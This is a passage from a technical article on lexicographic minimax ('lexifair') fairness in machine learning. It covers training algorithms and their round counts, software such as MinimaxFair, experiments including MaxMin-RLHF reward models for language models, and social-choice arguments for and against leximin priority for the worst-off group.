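For regression, the learner uses *gradient descent*, which changes the model's coefficients slightly in the direction that reduces the payoff fastest. After the audit of Q above, that direction depends only on the losses of groups 2 and 3. If a step takes the coefficients outside the allowed range, the program moves them to the nearest point inside it. The learner adjusts the cap c₂ in the same way, lowering it a little when the top-2 sum isn't the worst violation and raising it by 20 times as much when it is.

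After the last round, the program averages the coefficients from all the rounds to produce one deterministic model. The guarantee covers linear and logistic regression and does not need a learning oracle.

Gradient descent does not work for zero-one loss, because a small change in the coefficients usually changes no predictions at all. For classification, the learner instead uses a method called *follow the perturbed leader*:

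1. Add up the auditor's penalty weights from all previous rounds.
2. Convert them into a cost for misclassifying each person. A penalty of w on group k adds w/nₖ for each of its members.
3. Add random noise to the costs.
4. Ask the learning oracle for the model with the lowest total cost.

If the lender's data include 200 people from group 2 and 100 from group 3, the audit of Q adds a penalty of 0.105 for each mistake in group 2, 0.21 for each mistake in group 3, and nothing for mistakes in group 1. Because of the noise, the learner's choice is a probability distribution over models. This distribution can be too large to write down, so the program approximates it by repeating steps 3 and 4 many times. The resulting model is randomised, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

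The classification guarantee also depends on the learning oracle, but for most model classes, no known efficient method always finds the classifier with the fewest weighted errors. Developers usually train on a smooth substitute such as log loss, the objective of logistic regression. Diana and colleagues explain that for MinimaxFair, the guarantee then applies to log loss, and the algorithm is only a heuristic for the error rate.

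### How many rounds the guarantees require

For regression, level j takes this many rounds:

Nⱼ = 4j² × (GD + M)² × (2α + jM)² / α⁴

Here D is the largest distance between two allowed sets of coefficients, and G limits how fast the loss can change as the coefficients change. If G, D and M are all 1, the formula gives:

| Level | Rounds with a slack of 0.1 | Rounds with a slack of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
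| 1 | 230,400 | 3,097,600 |
| 2 | 3,097,600 | 45,158,400 |
| 3 | 14,745,600 | 221,414,400 |

For a small slack, the number of rounds grows roughly with the fourth power of the level, and halving the slack multiplies the number of rounds by up to 16. The number of groups does not appear in the formula, although more groups take longer to sort and allow more levels. These figures are not directly comparable with the 55 rounds for MinimaxFair, because a round here is one gradient step, while a MinimaxFair round is a complete training run.

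For classification, the formula is far more demanding:

Nⱼ = 256 × (2α + j)² × n³ / (α⁴ × n_min²)

With 1,000 applicants, 100 of them in the smallest of three groups (n_min = 100), and a slack of 0.1, level 1 takes about 370 billion rounds. For a 95% chance of success, each round needs more than 500 million calls to the learning oracle. That is too many calls to run in practice, although Diana and colleagues call the method efficient because the number of calls grows only polynomially.

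These numbers are enough for any data that meet the assumptions, but they are not measured run times. A developer can stop much earlier if the average choices are already close to an equilibrium, because the three-step argument doesn't depend on the number of rounds. To check how close they are, the developer can sort the average model's losses to find how much the auditor could still gain, and do one weighted training run to find how much the learner could gain.

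### Minimising an exponential sum

A developer can also combine all the levels into one objective:

choose h to minimise exp(s × L₁(h)) + … + exp(s × L_K(h))

The positive number s controls how much more the high losses count. When s is large, the term for the largest loss dominates the sum. Among models with the same largest loss, the second-largest then matters most, and so on. The lender's models have these sums:

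| Model | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.76 | 63.6 | 3,038 |
| Q | 3.83 | 43.5 | 818 |
| R | 3.83 | 37.3 | 552 |
| E | 4.13 | 73.6 | 1,806 |

P has the lowest sum for s = 1, and R has the lowest for s = 10. For s = 20, the ranking matches the lexifair order of R, Q, E, P, and R is also better than any mixture of the four models. If the losses are convex, the objective is too, so one training problem replaces the series of levels.

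Abernethy and colleagues prove that the minimiser approaches the lexifair losses as s grows, provided the set of loss vectors is lexicographically stable. The two largest losses converge quickly even without this condition. They are never more than (ln K)/s above their lexifair values, a bound of about 0.011 for three groups and s = 100.

The third-largest loss and those after it can take much longer. The models V and W, which have losses of (0.50, 0.50, 0) and (0.52, 0, 0.50), illustrate this. The lexifair choice is V alone, with a smallest loss of 0, but the exponential objective always gives W some weight. The table shows the smallest loss of the best mixture, both for these losses and for a version of W with a loss of 0.5002 on group 1:

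| s | W's loss on group 1 is 0.52 | W's loss on group 1 is 0.5002 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.078 |
| 1,000 | 0.0031 | 0.0078 |

The closer W is to being minimax, the larger s must be to rule it out. Abernethy and colleagues prove that no value of s is large enough for every problem. For any s, they can construct two models whose best mixture has a third-largest loss at least 1/3 above its lexifair value.

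A large s also makes it harder to solve the training problem accurately enough. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the convergence proof requires a solution whose sum exceeds the minimum by less than 1, because a group with zero loss adds only 1 to the sum. For V and W with s = 100, the minimum is about 6 × 10²¹.

### Multiplicative weights with a decreasing rate

MinimaxFair updates its weights with a rule from a family called *multiplicative weights*. In the lender's example, MinimaxFair settled on R, the lexifair model, although it was designed only to find a minimax model. Two rounds of Q had given group 2 more weight, which made R the better choice.

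This doesn't always happen. Abernethy and colleagues cite a 2010 result by one of them, Umar Syed, which describes a family of games where multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate never converges to the lexicographic solution. With a constant rate, the weights depend on each group's total loss over all rounds, so even a small difference in average loss eventually produces an enormous difference in weight.

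Abernethy and colleagues fix this by using a rate of s/t in round t, so that the weights depend on the average loss so far:

weight of group k ∝ exp(s × average loss of group k in the earlier rounds)

The learner still calls the learning oracle once per round. With this rate, the procedure is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for convex optimisation, applied to the logarithm of the exponential sum, divided by s. After N rounds, the error in that quantity is at most of order s × ln N / N. For s = 100 and ignoring the constant factor, this bound is 0.69 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0014 after a million. Increasing s brings the target closer to the lexifair losses but slows the algorithm. As with the exponential objective itself, the third and later losses may still be far from their lexifair values.

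### Linear programs for choosing a cohort

Some lexicographic problems do not need a learning oracle or a game. In the panel problem of Henzinger and colleagues, each group gives every candidate a value between 0 and 1, and its benefit from a panel, or *cohort*, is the sum of the values it gave the chosen members. The algorithm selects candidate i with probability xᵢ, and the probabilities add up to the desired cohort size.

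The expected benefits are linear in these probabilities, so each level is a linear program. The algorithm solves it with the *ellipsoid method*, which repeatedly tries a solution and needs only one constraint that the solution violates. The algorithm finds that constraint by sorting, as in the auditor's check. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the running time is polynomial in the numbers of candidates and groups.

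Selecting each candidate independently also limits how far a group's actual benefit is likely to fall below its expected benefit. Suppose a cohort of about 50 is selected from 100 candidates, and a group's expected benefit is 25. The group then has a more than 95% chance of getting at least half that amount. Other distributions with the same expected benefits may guarantee only a 1/3 chance of this. If the cohort must have exactly 50 members, a rounding procedure can ensure that size without changing the expected benefits.

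The problem becomes NP-hard if the organiser wants one definite cohort instead of probabilities, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Henzinger and colleagues prove this using the *minimum hitting set* problem, which asks for the smallest collection of elements that includes at least one from each of several given sets:

1. Treat each element as a candidate and each set as a group. A group assigns a value of 1 to the candidates in its set and 0 to everyone else.
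2. A cohort gives every group a benefit of at least 1 exactly when it includes someone from every set.
3. An algorithm that finds the cohort with the highest minimum benefit could therefore solve the hitting set problem by trying cohort sizes of 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The proof considers only the worst-off group, so even the first level is hard. It remains hard if the algorithm is allowed to fall short of the best minimum benefit by any fixed amount below 0.5.

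Linear programming can also help a lender who has already trained a few models and only needs to decide how to mix them. An ordinary solver can handle this problem when the top-j sums are written in their compact form.

### Software and newer algorithms

Amazon Science's *MinimaxFair* is a Python package for minimax fairness and the variant that caps group losses. It supports linear and logistic regression, perceptrons and small neural networks, and it can measure loss by squared error, log loss, error rate, or false positive or false negative rate. Its description doesn't mention lexifairness beyond the first level. The package has an Apache 2.0 licence, and its developers last updated it about five years ago, according to its entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

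*M²FGB* (2025) applies a minimax objective to gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small parts that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The method also gives some weight to the average loss, so it would choose Q over R, just as a minimax method that breaks ties by average loss would.

A more general algorithm for the full ordering comes from research on dividing goods and choosing public projects. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, a 2025 conference paper, shows how to find a leximin lottery with a solver that only maximises weighted sums of benefits. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and produces a lottery over a manageable number of outcomes. If the outcomes are classifiers and the benefits are group accuracies, the solver is a learning oracle, so the algorithm should also apply to lexifairness, although the paper does not test it on machine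 learning.

The algorithm also works with an imperfect solver. If the solver always reaches at least 90% of the best weighted sum, the lottery ranks at least as high as one that gives every group 90% of its leximin benefit. For the lender, R's lowest accuracy is 0.70, so the worst-off group would have at least 0.63 accuracy, or a loss of at most 0.37. Earlier methods needed a good approximate solver for the program at each level, and the researchers failed to build one for several hard problems. They prove that a weaker solver is enough. Its solution only has to match those that put at most 90% of the probability on useful outcomes and the rest on an outcome that benefits nobody.

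*Maximin Relative Improvement*, from 2026, keeps the sequence of levels but compares groups by relative improvement instead of loss. It maximises the smallest relative improvement of any group, then the second smallest, and so on, so the group with the highest loss may not come first.

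## What do experiments show?

Diana and colleagues introduced lexifairness in a paper that contains definitions, algorithms and theorems but no experiments. In *Multi-distribution Learning*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) give a newer algorithm for the same ordering and show that an approximate solution can be as easy to find as an approximate minimax one. Their abstract mentions no experiments either. No published study appears to train a lexifair model on real data and compare its second and third largest group losses with those of a minimax model, so most of the evidence concerns minimax fairness.

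Organisations use leximin to allocate things when they can calculate the benefits instead of estimating them from a sample. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* describes LEXIMIN, an algorithm that applies this ordering to volunteers' chances of being selected. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such assemblies, adopted it to replace an algorithm that gave some volunteers almost no chance even when much more equal chances were possible.

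Leximin did less well in *Weighted Fairness in Multi-User Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling* (2026), which compares ways to share a satellite's time among users. A weighted version of leximin produced fairly equal results in two settings with many conflicting requests but very unequal ones in a realistic setting. The paper suggests this was because the solver ran out of time. Ordered weighted averages gave consistently more equal results. But leximin isn't designed to maximize equality, so this comparison doesn't show which method was better for the worst-off users.

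### Minimax training on real data

In 2021, Diana and colleagues tested MinimaxFair, their reweighting algorithm for minimax fairness, on several public data sets. Four of the results give details about individual groups, all measured here on the training data:

| Data set | Prediction | Groups | Losses under the minimax model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (4,904 people arrested in Florida) | Reoffending within two years | Race and sex | Error rates from about 0.295 to 0.325 |
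| Bike (8,760 hours in Seoul) | Bicycles rented | Season | Spring and Summer highest, Winter and Autumn lower |
| Communities and Crime (1,594 US communities) | Violent crime rate | Largest racial group | Three groups nearly tied, white communities slightly lower |
| Internet Traffic (50,790 connections) | Attack or normal use | Network protocol | Largest error rate 0.0022 |

On COMPAS, requiring equal error rates raised every group's error to between 0.38 and 0.39, so even the worst-off group did worse than under the minimax model. Both methods used the same type of classifier, so that doesn't explain the difference. On Bike, the equality requirement raised the errors for Winter and Autumn to the minimax value and left the other two seasons unchanged. These results favour minimax fairness over equal losses, but they don't show how it compares with lexifairness.

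On the Communities and Crime data set, the largest mean squared error for any group fell to slightly under 0.02. The paper gives the starting errors as 0.005 for mostly white communities and 0.3 for mostly Black ones. The second number is probably a misprint, perhaps for 0.03, because crime rates in this data set are scaled to between 0 and 1, and a model that predicted 0.5 for every community would have an error of at most 0.25. The largest error therefore probably fell by much less than the factor of fifteen that the printed numbers would give.

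The researchers also tested two models on data withheld from training. On Bike, the errors for all four seasons were almost the same as in training. On Internet Traffic, the largest error rate rose from 0.0022 to 0.0029. The worst-off group changed from connections using the TCP protocol to those using ICMP, although no group's error rate changed by more than 0.0013.

Other data sets show larger changes. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compares minimax training with three other methods and finds that all four are less fair on test data than on training data. Its measures include differences between groups in the rate of positive predictions, so they cannot be compared directly with group losses.

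The results also depend on the choice of loss. If the loss is the false positive rate, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is both minimax and lexifair, because it has no false positives in any group. On COMPAS, this model misclassifies 44% of people. Diana and colleagues therefore minimised the average error while capping each group's false positive rate. A cap of 0.05 gave an average error of 0.39.

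### What near-ties mean for the later levels

Diana and colleagues explain that near-ties like those on Communities and Crime are common. If models can vary continuously, training can usually keep lowering the largest group loss at another group's expense until the two losses are equal. When most groups' losses are stuck at the minimax value, the later levels of lexifairness can improve little.

But groups can be tied without being stuck, like group 2 under the lender's model Q.

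The group weights from minimax training can distinguish between these cases. Consider the weights, adding up to 1, that make the lowest achievable weighted loss as high as possible. With randomised models, this weighted loss equals the minimax value, m. After enough rounds, MinimaxFair's average weights, scaled to add up to 1, come close to meeting this condition. Any group with a positive weight in the exact solution is stuck:

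1. A minimax model has a loss of at most m on every group.
2. Its weighted loss is at least m, because no model achieves a lower one.
3. The weighted average can only reach m if every group with a positive weight has a loss of exactly m.

In the lender's example, group 3 has all the weight. Group 2 has none, so its tie with group 3 under Q may be avoidable, and R shows that it is.

This also shows when lexifairness could differ from minimax fairness with ties broken by average loss. Suppose everyone belongs to exactly one group. If only one group has zero weight, only its loss can vary between minimax models, and both methods make that loss as small as possible. So the methods can differ only if at least two groups have zero weight. On Communities and Crime, if the three nearly tied groups all have positive weights, the later levels of lexifairness can help only the white communities, and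 breaking ties by average loss would help them just as much.

On Bike, Winter and Autumn have losses below the minimax value, so both must have zero weight. The later levels could matter there if lowering one season's loss raised the other's. Such a conflict is less likely because the model receives the season as an input, so it can partly adjust its predictions for each season separately.

### When ordinary training is already lexifair

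A flexible model may not face a trade-off between groups. *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) proves that minimising the average loss on the training data produces a lexifair model under two conditions. The features must reveal each person's group, and the model class must be able to combine any two of its models by using one for a group and the other for everyone else. Decision trees of unlimited depth meet the second condition because they can split on group membership first.

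The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the model with the lowest average loss is not the best one in the class for some group.
2. Build a new model that uses that group's best model for its members and the original model for everyone else. The two conditions ensure that this model is in the class.
3. The new model has a lower average loss than the original, which is impossible.

Every group therefore has the lowest loss any model in the class can give it, and no group needs priority. For overlapping groups, Singh and colleagues apply the result to every combination, such as Black women or white men. A model that is best for each combination is also best for women as a whole, because their loss is a weighted average of the losses for the combinations of women.

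The researchers tested the prediction on 36 combinations of data set and grouping. They trained five types of model with both ordinary average-loss training and MinimaxFair, and gave every model the group as an input. For all five types, statistical tests on held-out data supported the conclusion that ordinary training's accuracy on the worst-off group was, on average, at most one percentage point below MinimaxFair's.

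The results for log loss were less uniform. The tests supported a similar conclusion for random forests, neural networks and linear support vector classifiers, but not for logistic regression or decision trees with a maximum depth of eight. One would expect a trade-off with logistic regression because it generally cannot combine two models in the way the theorem requires.

These tests have several weaknesses as evidence about lexifairness:

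- They compare only the worst-off group's results, so they test the first level of lexifairness, although the theorem covers every level.
- Of the 36 combinations, 24 come from the American Community Survey, with the same four states and three prediction tasks grouped once by sex and once by race. They are not 36 independent tests.
- Some neural networks trained with MinimaxFair had very low accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect that the algorithm struggled with a non-convex loss, so ordinary training may have matched it partly because minimax training failed.
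- The researchers say that the match weakens as trees become less flexible. Their test supported it at depths of eight and four but not two, and the evidence was stronger at four than at eight.

Singh and colleagues report that earlier studies found similar results with neural networks, including *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, which used patient records. They recommend testing ordinary training before trying a more complicated method. For lexifairness, a developer could also train a separate model for each group. If the shared model does as well for every group as that group's own model, the later levels won't improve the results.

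Running this check only on the training data is not enough, because a model that memorises the data has zero loss on every group. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Adult, a data set for predicting whether someone has a high income. A decision tree trained with another fairness toolkit had 100% accuracy on the training data, so it identified every high earner in every group. On test data, its accuracy fell to 81%, and the share of high earners it identified differed by 8.8 percentage points between groups.

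### When minimax training makes a difference

Ordinary and minimax training can differ greatly if the groups depend on the outcome. Delaney and colleagues trained XGBoost, a flexible model made of many decision trees, on the Adult data with four groups: women and men with high incomes, and women and men without them. The features cannot fully reveal these groups, since otherwise there would be nothing left to predict. The results on test data were:

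| Method | Lowest group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% | 86.6% |
| Minimax training | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| OxonFair | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Minimax training raised the lowest group accuracy by 18.3 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy by 2.5. OxonFair, which adjusts each sex's decision threshold using validation data, did slightly better on both measures. This may be partly because the minimax model overfit, since its lowest group accuracy was 85.2% on the training data. The table doesn't include results for the other three groups, so we can't tell from it whether a lexifair model would have served them better.

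A flexible model can also face a trade-off if it cannot tell apart groups whose outcomes differ. *MixMax* (2024) handles such cases by finding the worst-case mixture of the groups' data and then training an ordinary model on it. On variants of an income data set and a data set of face images, this gave XGBoost better results for the worst-off group than giving each group equal weight.

### Federated learning

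In federated learning, many devices or organisations, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Researchers often want the model to work well for every client, and according to *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025), they typically assess this by the accuracy of the worst-off 10%. With 100 clients, the average error rate of the worst ten is the top-10 sum divided by ten. As with any single top-j sum, the result can be good even when the worst-off client has a very high loss.

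Other studies report how much accuracy varies between clients. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) warns that researchers often confuse this measure with priority for the worst-off.

*Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) shows that fairness between clients also differs from fairness between demographic groups. Suppose the clients are two hospitals with identical patient populations, 90% from one group and 10% from another. Every model then has the same loss at both hospitals, so minimax training across hospitals minimises the average loss and gives the smaller group no priority. The paper develops a separate algorithm for demographic groups, but it still minimises only the largest group loss.

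### Language models

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. They fit a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, a single reward model mostly reflects the majority's preferences.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) tested a reward model on two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times larger, its accuracy on the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

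The paper's solution is to fit a separate reward model for each group and train the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest reward. The researchers applied it to Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and measured how often each group would prefer the new answers to the original model's. The table shows these win rates for three pairs of groups, with the first group's rate before the second's:

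| Pair of groups | MaxMin training | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, first group 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The middle column is the better comparison for MaxMin training, because the MaxMin models seem to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. Compared with that column, MaxMin training improves the second group's results by 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. Compared with the single reward model in the last column, the second group gains 10 to 15 points.

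*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses the case where a minority group is so small that MaxMin training has too little data to estimate its preferences accurately. Training may then optimize the wrong objective for that group. The paper proposes learning features that the groups' preferences have in common, so that the majority's data also helps train the minority's reward model.

The MaxMin tests with Tulu2-7B cannot show the value of the later levels because they use only two groups at a time. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) studied more groups. They trained reward models on preferences from seven countries and improved results for minority groups by up to 7 points, but their method balances the groups through weights rather than ranking them from worst to best.

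### An experiment that would isolate the later levels

The most informative experiment would compare lexifairness with minimax fairness that breaks ties by average loss. Comparing it only with ordinary training would not separate the benefit of the first level from that of the later ones. MinimaxFair without a tie-break is also an unreliable baseline, because algorithms of this kind can approach the lexifair solution on their own, as Abernethy and colleagues show.

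The four groups in the Adult data would be a good first test. Suppose every minimax model makes errors on 20% of men in each income group, but a model can treat women separately and could reach an error rate of 15% for both groups of women. Minimax fairness would allow an error rate of up to 20% for either group of women. If few women have high incomes, breaking ties by average loss would favour a model that misclassifies 20% of those women in exchange for fewer errors on the much larger group of other women. Lexifairness would choose a model with a 15% error rate for both groups of women.

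To measure what each level contributes, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Find the minimax value, and choose a ceiling slightly above it that every later model must meet on the training data.
2. Among the models that meet the ceiling, find the one with the lowest average loss. This is the baseline.
3. Minimise the top-2 sum under the same ceiling, cap it near its minimum, and again choose the model with the lowest average loss.
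4. Add the remaining levels in the same way, and compare all the group losses after each step on held-out data.

The limit on the largest loss should stay the same throughout, because loosening it slightly can greatly change the other losses. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with different random splits of the data, since the lexifair solution may vary from sample to sample.

The held-out groups would need to be fairly large. If two models disagree on 10% of a group's members and their error rates differ by 0.02, the group needs about 1,000 members for that difference to be twice its standard error. For a difference of 0.01, it would need about 4,000.

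## Should the worst-off group always come first?

Experiments can measure how much each group gains or loses under lexifairness, but they can't determine whether the trade-off is justified. When the lender switches from Q to R, group 2's loss falls by 0.08 and group 1's rises by 0.09. Anyone who endorses the switch must believe that group 2 has a stronger claim to improvement because its loss is higher.

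Part of the case for lexifairness doesn't depend on that belief. A lexifair model can't be improved for one group without making another worse off, whereas a minimax model sometimes can. Giving priority to worse-off groups needs a further argument, and social choice theorists have provided one based on axioms.

### The axioms behind the ordering

Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, describe a theorem that Peter Hammond proved in 1976. It states that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies three conditions. If each group counts as one person and a lower loss as a greater benefit, the conditions are:

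- *Strong Pareto*: A model ranks higher than another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Models with the same loss on every group rank equally.
- *Anonymity*: Swapping the losses of two groups does not change a model's rank.
- *Hammond equity*: Suppose two models differ only in their losses on two groups, and the same one of these groups is worse off under both. The model that is better for the worse-off group ranks at least as high, however much more the other group loses.

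The ranking must also be transitive and cover every possible list of losses for a fixed number of groups. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove a version for rules that turn people's utilities into a complete ranking of at least three alternatives. They also require the ranking of any two alternatives to depend only on the utilities in those two, and their equity condition requires the outcome that is better for the worse-off person to rank strictly higher.

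The lender's models show how the conditions work together:

1. Q has losses of 0.12, 0.30 and 0.30. Imagine a model with losses of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30. By Hammond equity, it is at least as good as Q, because group 2 is still worse off than group 1 but has a lower loss than before.
2. R has losses of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.30. By strong Pareto, it ranks above the imagined model.
3. By transitivity, R ranks above Q.

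The general proof repeats the first step for each group that loses out and uses anonymity to match groups by their position in the sorted list. The ranking must cover all conceivable losses because the models imagined in the proof may not exist.

The theorem depends mainly on Hammond equity, which is a demanding condition. Under it, lowering one group's loss from 0.300 to 0.299 justifies raising another's from 0.12 to 0.298. D'Aspremont and Gevers call their version "extremist". Bosmans and Ooghe point out that applying the condition doesn't always reduce inequality. It favours benefits of (11, 11, 1,000, 1,000) over (10, 100, 1,000, 1,000), although the first is more unequal by the Gini index and several other standard measures. The theorem is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that the worse-off of two groups should always take priority. But it shows that someone who accepts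 this for two groups must also let the worst-off group outweigh any number of others.

D'Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin without the equity condition. They assume instead that we can compare people's levels of welfare but not the sizes of their gains. They also require the ranking to ignore people whose welfare is the same under every alternative, and they rule out the ordering that puts the best-off first. If only levels are comparable, applying the same increasing function to every group's loss must not change the ranking. Ranking by the sum of the group losses fails this test. P has a lower sum than R (0.65 compared with 0.73), but if we square every loss, R has the lower sum (0.183 compared with 0.203), while the lexifair order stays the same.

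This argument is weaker for error rates, because differences between them have a clear meaning, such as two more errors per 100 people for a difference of 0.02. The lender would choose P if we could compare people's gains but not their levels of benefit, because nearly the same axioms would then lead to adding up everyone's benefits. D'Aspremont and Gevers think that once we compare people at all, it is most natural to allow comparisons of both gains and levels.

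Leximin also lacks continuity, so tiny errors in the losses can change its ranking. Bosmans and Ooghe prove that maximin, the counterpart of minimax fairness, is the only ranking that satisfies anonymity, Hammond equity, continuity and a weaker Pareto condition. This weaker condition requires a model to rank higher only when it is better for every group. Someone who accepts anonymity and Hammond equity must therefore choose between continuity and the guarantee against waste.

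### A tiny gain against a large loss

Absolute priority for the worst-off group can require large losses for a small gain. In an example from Henzinger and colleagues, two groups can have benefits of either (0.01, 0.01) or (0, 1). Leximin selects the first option, so the second group gives up 0.99 to raise the first group's benefit by 0.01. Leximin would make the same choice if a hundred groups each had to give up 0.99.

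Defenders of priority can reply that the number of people affected sometimes shouldn't matter. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) quotes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station, and rescuing him requires interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching. But Jones has far more at stake than any viewer, while the worst-off group in the example has almost nothing at stake, so it seems reasonable both to rescue Jones and to choose (0, 1).

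A rule that delivers both judgements is hard to find. Suppose it includes two principles:

- A gain of 10 for one poor person outweighs a loss of 1 for each of any number of rich people.
- A gain of 10 for each of at least 100 people outweighs a loss of 1 for one person.

Sakamoto proves that principles of this kind conflict. With these numbers, the proof needs 11 poor people and 12,100 people who are rich enough to stay rich throughout:

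1. Give each poor person 10, one at a time, and take 1 from every rich person each time. The first principle approves of all 11 changes, which cost each rich person 11 in total.
2. Take 1 from a poor person and give 10 to each of 100 rich people. Do this 11 times for each poor person, choosing 100 different rich people each time. The second principle approves of all 121 changes, which together reach every rich person once.
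3. Each poor person has gained 10 and lost 11, and each rich person has lost 11 and gained 10. Everyone is worse off by 1, although the rule counted every change as an improvement.

Sakamoto avoids the conflict by requiring the gains in the second principle to reach a certain share of the population instead of a fixed number of people. One rule that works combines the average benefit with the total amount by which people fall below a threshold, with weights that depend on population size. For the lender, a similar score would be w × (total loss above 0.25) + (1 − w) × (average group loss). Of the four models, R has the best score if w is above about 0.21, and P has the best score if w is below that.

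This solution gives up *replication invariance*, the condition that the ranking of two outcomes stays the same if we replace each person with the same number of copies. Sakamoto proves that replication invariance, anonymity and strong Pareto, combined with a moderate-sounding principle, imply leximin. The principle is that for any gain to one person, there is some smaller loss that the gain outweighs, no matter how many better-off people suffer it.

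Suppose that lowering one group's loss by 0.05 outweighs raising the loss of each better-off group by 0.001. Two groups have losses of 0.40 and 0.10, and we make 200 copies of each. We then lower the losses of the first group's copies to 0.35 one at a time, each time raising the loss of every copy of the second group by 0.001, until the second group's copies reach 0.30. By replication invariance, losses of (0.35, 0.30) are at least as good as (0.40, 0.10) for the original two groups, so lowering the first group's loss by 0.05 has outweighed raising the second's by 0.20. With smaller gains and more copies, the same reasoning leads to absolute priority. A developer with a fixed list of groups can avoid this conclusion by rejecting replication invariance, which matters most for comparing populations of different sizes.

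Henzinger and colleagues take a more practical approach and ignore small differences. Their *ε-significant* version of leximin keeps every option within ε of the best one in each round. If ε is 0.05, both options in their example remain after the first round, because 0 is within 0.05 of 0.01. Only (0, 1) is kept in the second. Because the rule always applies the full tolerance ε, it can reject the exact leximin solution, as it does here.

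The ε-significant version always keeps at least one model, because the model with the lowest loss in each round passes. The earlier trade-off rule that ignores tiny harms can reject every model. It does so in the example with sorted losses of (1.00, 0.38), (0.99, 0.42), (0.98, 0.46) and (0.97, 0.50), because several insignificant harms add up to a significant one. With ε = 0.02, the ε-significant version selects the second model. The last three models pass the first round because their largest losses are within 0.02 of the lowest, 0.97. Of these, only the second model has a second-largest loss within 0.02 of the lowest, 0.42.

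The result can depend heavily on ε. If the lender doesn't randomise, only R remains when ε is 0.05. When ε is 0.10, P remains after the first two rounds, and its loss of 0.05 for group 1 then sets a cap of 0.15, which R exceeds, so the final choice is between P and Q.

Another option is to weaken the priority with an ordered weighted average. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) describes one that ranks groups from worst-off to best-off and gives each a fixed fraction of the weight of the group before it. With two groups, (0, 1) beats (0.01, 0.01) whenever the better-off group has more than about 1% of the worse-off group's weight, so the average can strongly favor the worse-off group and still avoid the extreme result.

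Sakamoto warns that such weights shrink almost to zero in large populations. If each person has 1/1.01 of the weight of the next worse-off person and benefits count by their square roots, keeping one person at 100 instead of 90 outweighs raising 999,000 others from 100 to 300. The problem is smaller when there are few groups. With 20 groups and the same ratio, the best-off group still has 83% of the worst-off group's weight.

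### Groups that are hard to predict

A group may have the highest loss because its outcomes are hard to predict from the available data. If no model can lower that loss further, lexifairness moves on to the other groups. But if a model can lower it even slightly, lexifairness requires that reduction, even when it greatly increases the loss for groups that are easier to predict.

Suppose a hospital can choose among three models for two groups of patients. The lowest loss any model in the class achieves is 0.40 for group 1 and 0.05 for group 2. A baseline that gives everyone the same prediction has a loss of 0.50 for group 1 and 0.45 for group 2.

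| Model | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss | Largest regret | Smallest relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Y | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 70% |
| Z | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 30% |

Lexifairness selects X because its highest group loss is the smallest. Compared with Y, X lowers group 1's loss by 0.03 but raises group 2's by 0.20.

*Minimax regret* compares each group's loss with the best it could have:

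regret of group k = Lₖ(h) − Lₖ*

Here Lₖ* is the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves on group k. Z has the smallest maximum regret, with regrets of 0.07 for group 1 and 0.03 for group 2. But it lowers group 1's loss by only 0.03 from the baseline, when a reduction of 0.10 is possible. A shortfall of 0.07 counts as the same regret whether a group's loss could fall by 0.10 or by 0.40.

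*Maximin Relative Improvement* uses the share of the possible gain that each group receives:

relative improvement of group k = (Lₖ(h₀) − Lₖ(h)) / (Lₖ(h₀) − Lₖ*)

For each group, the baseline h₀ scores 0% and the group's own best model scores 100%. Y achieves 70% of the possible gain for group 1 and 75% for group 2, so it has the highest minimum score.

The paper justifies this measure by treating the groups as parties bargaining over a shared model. If they fail to agree, they get the baseline. For two groups, maximising the smaller relative improvement gives the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* from 1975. On compact, convex sets, it is the only solution that meets four conditions:

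- No alternative is better for one group without being worse for the other.
- The group labels don't matter.
- The solution doesn't depend on the units in which we measure each group's loss.
- If the model class grows but the baseline and the other group's best loss stay the same, a group does not become worse off.

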